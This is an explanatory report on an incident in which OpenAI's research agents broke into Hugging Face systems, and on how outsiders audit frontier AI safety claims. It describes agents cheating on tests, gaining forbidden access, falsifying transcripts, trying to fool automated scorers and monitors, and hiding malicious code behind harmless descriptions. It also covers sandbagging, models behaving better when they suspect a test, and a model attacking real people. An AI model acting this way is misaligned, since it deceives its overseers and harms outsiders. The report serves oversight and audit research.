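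OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, because the attempts to do so that they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators had no transcripts from July 19 to check this against.

The best protection against false records is a second set that the agents cannot reach. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. An investigator could take a random sample of those actions and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. A missing action would suggest that a transcript was incomplete or false. This check would be imperfect, since the agents had also broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

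### AI models as readers

Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that an AI model processes. If the average was two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, and one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them. For most of the reading, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

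The AI model the investigators used made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and in another task it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent sent malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators asked for a second AI review, which suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the step.

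The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model that reads the records of its own copies is also likely to share their blind spots. Having a model from another developer read the records too would have been useful. If that model's weights were public, it could have run on OpenAI's own computers, so no transcript would have had to leave the company.

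The investigators checked some of the AI's work by hand, but often had to defer to it. They could have made its errors easier to judge by reading a random sample of the excerpts it had classified and publishing how many it got wrong. That would have been especially useful for findings that something, such as attempts to deceive people, was rare, because a search that misses most cases will also find few.

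### How OpenAI's report differs

OpenAI and the investigators agree on the main points: an internal research model drove the attack, impossible test questions encouraged the cheating, and the agents tried to fool automated checks far more often than people. OpenAI adds that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

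The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answer to any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. The motive affects the remedy, because a company can deal with the theft of answers by hiding them better, but if agents want to pass off a false result as genuine, the company needs checks that the agents cannot influence. METR and Redwood give more evidence for their version, though it rests on AI-generated labels that they had not fully checked.

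The reports also seem to conflict about tampering. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed had affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The investigators found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, but OpenAI does not explain this. The investigators could not ask about it before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report.

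### Claims that no outsider has publicly confirmed

Checking OpenAI's report was outside the investigators' remit. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", so Goyal and colleagues are not quite right to call METR and Redwood's inquiry the only external one. But OpenAI does not say which findings CrowdStrike validated. The unconfirmed claims include:

- the incident did not affect customer data or OpenAI's products;
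- the safeguards on its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions;
- its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face;
- its changes to security and training will make another such incident less likely.

The claim about monitoring is weak evidence even if it is true, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so the system ought to detect it. In a better test, an outsider would invent new kinds of misbehavior, hide examples among ordinary transcripts, and count how many the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises.

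OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. That would be a large improvement, but a company that runs many agents needs a very low rate. Suppose that the share of agents that attack falls from 1% to 0.01%. If the company runs 10,000 agents and they act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still

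1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> = 63%.

One agent can be enough to start an incident. In July, hundreds joined the attack after a few had shared what they had discovered.

The parts of OpenAI's report that embarrass the company are easier to believe. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on these missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

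### Whether OpenAI had too much control

The strongest criticism of the inquiry is that its terms excluded OpenAI's own conduct. The investigators asked what the agents had done, but not why staff let the test continue after June 27 or why the company restarted such tests on July 7. The law firm that Cruise and GM paid after the 2023 crash did examine what staff had known and what they had told regulators. An unpaid investigator is not necessarily more useful than a paid one if the company can exclude the most awkward questions.

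OpenAI's right to remove material is another problem. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. It also removed details of how the main model was trained. The investigators state at the start of the published report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers therefore know whether the investigators thought a deletion mattered, but they cannot judge for themselves.

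A better agreement would have let OpenAI remove only certain kinds of information, such as personal data and unfixed security flaws, and named a neutral person to settle disputes. In Idaho, a judge settled such a dispute when a publisher wanted to keep its test booklet secret.

The investigators also had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. They write that they did not want to discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but the pressure is much the same as that on an auditor who hopes a client will rehire her.

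The argument for accepting such terms is that OpenAI's account would otherwise probably have been the only one. The investigators started work eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role and published four weeks later, while the company was still investigating. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data, even though their first draft had said that they could not draw confident conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) repeats the investigators' view that the sharing of data and staff time set an "excellent precedent". Speed is also valuable if more incidents are likely. Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called this incident a "major warning shot" that might be the last.

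The reply is a convincing defense of conducting the inquiry, which revealed the falsified records and challenged OpenAI's explanation of the attack. A company seeking only good publicity would hardly have wanted those results. But the reply does not justify accepting the same limits next time. A short first inquiry into the agents' behavior could lead to a longer one into the company's decisions, with terms set by someone other than the company. Proposals for permanent outside evaluators would settle some of those terms before anything goes wrong.

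### What the law required, and the official inquiries

According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger any mandatory report. They note that California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. Cruise, by contrast, had to report its crash. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on July 21.

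METR and Redwood's inquiry also depended on OpenAI's consent. The investigators had no legal power to demand documents or question witnesses. If OpenAI had refused a request, they could only have said so in their report, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from it.

Officials have stronger powers than METR and Redwood. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. The week the two reports came out, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident. According to Axios, other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Alabama's investigators can seek evidence on subjects that the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded, including the decision of June 27, though they might not publish what they learn.

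The main model is also evidence. OpenAI says it moved the model to restricted storage and removed the other available copies. As long as the company keeps the stored copy, a later investigator could run the experiments that METR and Redwood could not.

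## Auditing the safety claims of frontier AI developers

OpenAI let outsiders examine its agents only after the agents had attacked another company, but frontier developers regularly claim that a model cannot help build a weapon, that filters stop misuse, or that staff tested the model before release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies and check some of these safety claims. American law did not require this, and the companies chose the evaluators.

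### Five kinds of safety claim

The evidence an auditor needs depends on what the claim is about:

| Subject | Example of a claim | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack | Set it hard tasks with its safeguards switched off |
| Safeguards | Filters block nearly all requests for such help | Try to get around the filters |
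| Behavior | The model does not work against its developer | Run realistic tests; read records of real use and training |
| Security | Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights | Attempt a break-in; read the access logs |
| Process | The company tests every model before release | Read decision records; interview staff |

An auditor can disprove a developer's claim that a model cannot do something by getting the model to do it once. Failing to get the model to do it is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the auditor may have prompted the model poorly or given it too few tools. Claims that a developer followed a particular process are easier to check, but a company can faithfully follow a poor process, as the audits of Waymo's safety program showed.

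Claims about a model's behavior are the hardest to audit, because misbehavior may be rare and one claim often depends on another. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, examine four claims that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that reasoning were not detectable, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence, because staff could have missed the attempts.

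### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for audits of frontier developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far outsiders can rely on an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
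| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company hides; practices that differ from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Faults outside the samples; long-running concealment |
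| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | The internal workings of all models, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as a compromised monitoring system |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised chip supplies |

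An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might add that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. She would also check that the company was using the same model she tested, which an AAL-1 auditor largely takes on trust.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they considered both dates uncertain.

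The main obstacle is proving that something, such as a secret training run, did not happen. To rule one out, an auditor has to account for the company's computing power, and records that the company could have edited are not enough. AAL-4 would therefore need chips that produce verifiable records of what they have run, and several audit teams that share no tools. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

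Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper's scale also lists what each kind of audit would miss.

### Where current outside testing falls on the scale

In January, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 the best anyone had achieved. Companies have since offered more. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. At the end of that month, President Trump and AI executives signed a White House accord that calls for independent checks but does not explain how to do them, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

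Anthropic's agreement with METR, an outside evaluator, is the most extensive of its kind. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). By contrast, when METR investigated OpenAI's agents that summer, OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information.

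This arrangement has the access of AAL-2 and some features of AAL-3. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR cannot examine everything and six people cannot watch the whole company. Anthropic's agreement with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is much narrower. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so its work is at most AAL-1.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. This access resembles AAL-2 for the four claims Apollo is testing. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has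 approved. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms are based on the published terms.

Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps rumors out of the findings, but it also makes the most useful interviews the hardest to publish, since those are the ones in which an employee describes a problem that nobody wrote down. thezvi welcomes the four evaluators but concludes that their terms do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

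*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it does reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

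Funding evaluators is a separate problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, while METR uses its own funds and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that, at minimum, an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture may struggle to avoid other business with developers because it helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reports and no settled way to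 fund evaluators.

### What the industry wants from outsiders

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating the tests or checking the reasoning. They can test how robust a safety claim is with their own methods. They can also supplement the developer's staff, for example with biologists who know which laboratory steps a novice would find hardest.

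An expert who helps a company design its own tests is doing valuable work, but she is not auditing the company. If she later judged the results, she would partly be judging her own work.

The forum is most convincing when it explains how a test can measure the wrong thing. A model may know a great deal about germs without being able to help anyone make a weapon, or solve the puzzles in a hacking competition without being able to break into a real company. Repeating such a test would confirm the score without correcting the mistake. The forum recommends repeating tests when a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold, which is a sensible use of limited time.

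It also argues that outsiders should complement internal safety teams, not replace them, and should receive only the minimum information necessary. Internal teams know the systems better, but an auditor often learns what information is necessary only after starting, as METR and Redwood did when they discovered falsified records on their third visit to OpenAI. The forum would also let developers decide when to bring outsiders in and how much they may examine. That is reasonable for expert help, but it weakens an audit because a company can avoid the examinations it expects to fail.

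### What more access buys

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of a model's internal computation it could access. They ran every combination 64 times.

In two of the three tasks, the probe had to separate bad responses from honest ones. The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

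| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes |
| Detect when a developer substitutes the response to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, but only with access |
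| Detect a lie by a language model | Four language models | The first internal layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it |

The differences make sense. A gap between two groups is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by looking at enough of them. But a bare yes or no doesn't show which query produced it, so an auditor using the probe without access could only guess whether the developer had substituted a response.

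For detecting lies, more data could replace much of the access to a model's internal layers. A probe using 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90, while one using 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92. A probe using 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output. This supports the industry's preference for limited access, since a developer could show an auditor one layer's activations without handing over the weights.

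Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes, which had learned from models told to lie about simple facts, on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which pressure led a model to change its usual answer, the probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 on two models, no better than guessing. More data usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognize the effects of an instruction to lie.

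An auditor has to train a lie detector on known lies and then use it to catch new ones, so a score of 0.99 in the laboratory could give her badly misplaced confidence. Goyal and colleagues tested only one general type of probe, so better detectors may still be possible. They also didn't vary access to training data, documents or staff.

Access to training data may matter more when nobody knows what to look for. The 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The sample is small, and because the successful teams had both the weights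 and the data, the result doesn't show how much each helped. It shows that skilled auditors who can only query a model can miss a fault that others find.

### When a model suspects a test

An AI model might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested, so it could pass an audit and misbehave afterwards. It can also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognize tests more often than researchers realize, and that a model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

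The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has tracked whether AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight might get harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

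Suppose that a model attacks computers outside its task in 5% of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. An auditor runs 1,000 tests, and the model suspects 960 of them. She should expect to see only two attacks, a rate of 0.2%. If she discards the 960 tests, she has 40 left, and the chance that she sees no attack in any of them is

0.95<sup>40</sup> = 13%.

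Even if none of those 40 tests out of the original thousand showed an attack, she could be 95% confident only that the true attack rate was below about 7%.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure how test awareness affected the model's choices by examining its internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the test results for it.

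The effect can go in either direction. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. This is good advice because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous whatever its reasons.

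More realistic tests help, and Anthropic now builds some from records of its own staff's work. But records of a model's actual use are the best evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Only the developer has those records, so auditors need at least AAL-2 access to check claims about behavior.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. They must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

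The ban on false statements could make a voluntary audit more powerful. If an evaluator tells a company that its claim is wrong and the company repeats the claim, it will find it hard to plead good faith. But the reporting duty is narrow. It did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, so California could not have penalized OpenAI for failing to report it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The governor's office said the act would take effect on January 1, 2027.

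The European Union's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, their developers have had to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice also requires developers that sign it to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified, which is a significant exception while evaluators are scarce.

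Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act came almost two years after it opened the case, so the lack of an early penalty would be weak evidence that developers comply.

Goyal and colleagues note that a US bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also require audits of frontier developers. The bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. On September 10, 2026, California's governor approved SB 1119, a narrower law that covers children's safety on companion chatbots. Goyal and colleagues list it among recent laws that require audits or related assessments.

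Older consumer protection law still applies to ordinary advertising. A developer that publishes a precise accuracy or safety figure needs a reasonable basis for it, as the sellers of weapon scanners and AI detectors did.

### What people suing over chatbots have asked for

Some plaintiffs want a court to appoint the auditor. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, and quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor.

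A monitor could check much of this from outside, using accounts registered to invented teenagers. But she would need internal records to learn how often real users had got around the protections. A court order could compel OpenAI to provide them, which no embedded evaluator can do. The order would also need a compliance metric. Otherwise, an instruction to "end conversations about methods of suicide" could lead the company to cut off a frightened teenager who was asking for help.

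Most plaintiffs have more reason to settle than to hold out for a monitor. In January 2026, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits without disclosing the terms. Such a settlement can compensate a family, but it gives other parents no findings about the product and no way to check whether the product has changed.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT. If the case ends in a consent decree, the decree could follow the Meta court judgment concerning teenagers, under which the company and the states choose an auditor together. A state that wins at trial may get less. After New Mexico won its case against Meta, the judge ordered the company to keep its chatbots from flirting with minors but refused to appoint a monitor.

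### One invented claim, from wording to consequence

Larkfield, a hypothetical frontier developer, uses AI agents in its own research. It announces that the agents work "under reliable monitoring" and hires an auditor to examine the claim at AAL-2.

Nobody can test a claim that a monitor is "reliable", so the auditor asks Larkfield for numbers. Larkfield now claims that its monitor alerts a person within ten minutes to at least 95% of attempts by an agent to enter computers outside the agent's task, including kinds of attempt the monitor has not encountered before. It also claims that the monitor raises no more than two false alarms per 1,000 tasks. Both claims expire if Larkfield replaces the model or the monitor.

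**Access.** The auditor gets the monitor's code and a random sample of logs, and she interviews staff in private. She confirms that the version she tests is the one Larkfield uses.

She writes 400 attempts and hides them in copies of real transcripts so that the monitor, which is also an AI model, is less likely to recognize the test. The monitor catches 297 of 300 familiar attempts and 71 of 100 new ones. It raises 30 false alarms in 20,000 ordinary tasks, or 1.5 per 1,000, which is within the limit.

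Larkfield points out that the monitor caught 92% overall, just below the target. The auditor replies that this figure depends on her choice of cases. If she had written 1,000 familiar attempts instead of 300, the same monitor would have scored over 96% and passed. She therefore reports the two rates separately. The rate for new attempts is 71%, with a margin of error of about nine points, so the claim is false.

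The auditor also reads 2,000 randomly chosen records of real work and finds no attempts. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of tasks contained one. But Larkfield ran a million tasks that quarter, so as many as about 1,500 of them could still have contained an attempt.

**Publication.** Larkfield asks her to remove her description of the new attempts, because future models might learn from it. She agrees, since readers don't need the details, and states that the deletion does not affect her conclusion.

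Larkfield could improve the monitor and pay for a second test with different attempts. It could also remove the words about new kinds of attempt from its claim, which would make the claim true without making anyone safer. The auditor cannot make this choice for the company. If Larkfield kept advertising the original claim, a regulator could act against it for deception but would not be required to.

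A better contract would specify, before the test, what happens if the monitor fails. Larkfield could agree to cut off its agents' access to outside networks until a new version of the monitor passed. A customer, an insurer or a court could require such a term.

### Secrets, cost and scarce auditors

The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator who has watched one developer train a model could take valuable techniques to a rival, even unintentionally. According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

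The first measure would discourage staff from speaking frankly. The second would make evaluators even scarcer, and an auditor who has seen only one company cannot easily tell which of its practices are unusual. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The court in Idaho took a similar approach to a publisher's secret test booklet.

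Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The expense would be a much greater burden for a small company near the frontier, which is a good reason to set the audit level according to the risk.

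More money cannot quickly produce experienced auditors, and the Frontier Model Forum counts few organizations able to do this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He is right that six people cannot audit the whole company, and AI models that read the documents for them also make mistakes. But six people can still determine whether a few well-chosen claims are true, if they choose the claims themselves.

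The most serious objection to these audits is that a weak one may be worse than none if it leads the public to believe a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues answer that auditors should state the assurance level and assumptions in every report, and that a report should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. This information would help careful readers such as insurers more than someone who sees only an advertisement naming the auditor, so a developer that cites an audit should have to state its level and date in the same place.

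The risk of being misled also comes mostly from favorable results. A pass at AAL-1 is weak evidence of how a model that can recognize tests will behave, but a failure is informative at any level. If an auditor gets a model to do something its developer said it could not do, the developer's claim is false, even if the auditor had only three weeks and black-box access.
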